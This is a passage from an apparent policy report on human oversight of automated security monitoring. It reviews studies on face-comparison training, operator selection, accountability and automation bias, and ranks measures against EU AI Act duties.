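Many agencies treat completing a training course as proof that someone can compare faces. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven courses, nine of them from police, border, passport and security agencies, and found that fewer than half told trainees that the task is difficult. They then tested four courses by measuring trainees' accuracy before and after the training.

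| Course | Trainees | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, about one hour each | 60 students | None |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | None |
| Three days, face to face | 32 police officers and civilian staff in the UK | Small gain on a standard test, none on images like those in casework |

The agency staff had worked in face-comparison roles for seven years on average. After the half-day course, 93% of them believed they had improved, against 31% of a comparison group that took a course on resolving conflicts. The three-day group scored 72% on the casework images, while untrained students scored 71%. A useless course may therefore do harm, because it makes staff more confident without making them more accurate, and it would still look successful in an employer's records.

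Short training may work if it teaches the right features. UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021) describes a test of two brief lessons. People taught to focus on ears and facial marks became 6% better at matching strangers' faces, while those taught to focus on face shape and the mouth did not improve. In both groups, about two-thirds or more thought they had improved. Towler (2021) suggests that professional courses fail because they do not specify which features to prioritise. The researchers measured the gain straight after the lesson, so the test does not show whether it lasts, and street cameras often do not show ears or small marks clearly.

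Choosing people who are already good at the task looks more promising, since passport officers' scores vary widely regardless of experience. Towler and colleagues recommend that agencies consider recruiting for natural ability and pooling several people's judgements. Researchers writing for Medical Xpress (2019) find it paradoxical that forensic examiners' skill seems to come from experience and training when the courses show no immediate benefit. Mentoring by senior colleagues may explain this.

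Selecting staff with a face-matching test takes little time. A common test has 40 pairs of faces and takes at most 20 minutes if each pair stays on screen for 30 seconds. It is too short to separate candidates of similar ability, since someone whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score anywhere from 68% to 92%, so employers should test candidates more than once. They should also count false matches and missed matches separately, because a person who tends to answer "same" can score well overall and still be poor at preventing wrongful stops. None of these studies measured whether a team chosen this way makes fewer errors on live alerts.

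### Accountability, authority and feedback

Employers can also change what operators are held accountable for. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students using an automated aid that they would have to account for part of their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than the other students. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect. If the finding transfers to control rooms, judging staff on response times is unlikely to make them check more carefully.

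Later evidence from students is consistent with this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates used an automated aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time to identify friends and enemies in a simulated battle. Those with the worse aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, where imposing accountability made no significant difference in simulated flights in computerised cockpits. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that link came from a post hoc analysis, and careful people may feel more accountable to begin with. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so being told they were accountable may have added little, and the same could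 be true of police officers.

Accountability has a drawback when the system is more accurate than the operator. An operator who expects blame for every wrong alert may override correct ones to be safe, and a manager may blame someone for trusting a system that is nearly always right. It would be fairer to assess an operator on a month of planted events, including the real ones they wrongly dismissed, than on a single bad outcome.

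Authority to override is harder to study in a laboratory because participants there nearly always have it. The case for giving it to operators comes from observation and incidents, such as those in Paris and at Kenwood. A site can test its arrangements cheaply with a drill in which an operator cancels an alert and someone times how long the cancellation takes to reach the guard or patrol.

Several measures above, including planted threats and practice with failures, involve feedback on outcomes, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Feedback only on forwarded alerts shows operators their false alarms but not the intruders they dismissed, which could make them more reluctant to forward anything. Having a colleague who does not know the first verdict review a small weekly sample of closed alerts would add feedback on missed intruders.

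### The measures by strength of evidence

The table ranks each measure by how certain its result is, so a measure can have strong evidence that it does not work. "Strong" means a large controlled test on people who do the job. "Moderate" means controlled experiments or repeated measurements that leave doubt about whether the results apply to security work. "Limited" means small or conflicting experiments, software tests, or field use without a comparison. The last column gives the AI Act duty that each measure would serve, though the Act may not require the measure itself.

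| Evidence | Measure | Result | Tested on people who do such work? | Duty it would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Short face-comparison courses | No gain in accuracy, more confidence | Yes, agency staff | Article 26, training |
| Moderate | Selection for face-matching ability | Large differences between people; gain on live alerts unmeasured | Yes, passport staff | Article 26, competence |
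| Moderate | Planted threats | Better detection of rare targets, and a regular measure of performance | Airports use them on screeners; the detection test was in a laboratory | Article 14(4)(a); Article 26, monitoring |
| Moderate | A forced step before the advice appears | Fewer people follow wrong advice, but many still do | No | Article 14(4)(b) |
| Moderate | Explanations or confidence alone | Better on average, much worse when the advice is wrong | No | Article 14(4)(c) |
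| Moderate | Graded alarms | Time saved; better decisions only where checking is impossible | No | Article 14(4)(c) |
| Limited | Practice with a failing system | Far fewer omissions at the first failure, if trainees practised that kind | No | Article 14(4)(b); Article 26, training |
| Limited | Only warning people about automation bias | Most still missed the first unreported fault | No | Article 14(4)(b) |
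| Limited | Accountability for accuracy | Helped students, but not pilots when imposed | Pilots, not guards | Article 14(4)(b), indirectly |
| Limited | Higher thresholds | Fewer alerts, more missed events | Yes, without a comparison | Article 14(3); Article 26, support |
| Limited | Filtering by a second AI model | Promising on test footage; hides its own errors | No | Article 14(3) |
| Limited | Merging duplicate alerts | Large possible saving | No | Article 14(3); Article 26, support |
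| Limited | Breaks, rotation and workload limits | Mixed results for breaks, rules of thumb for cameras | Screeners and scan readers, for breaks | Article 26, support |
| Limited | Feedback on outcomes | Seldom tested apart from other measures | Partly, in airport screening | Article 26, support and monitoring |
| No trials | Authority to cancel, pause or stop | Incidents show harm where it is missing | No | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); Article 26, authority |
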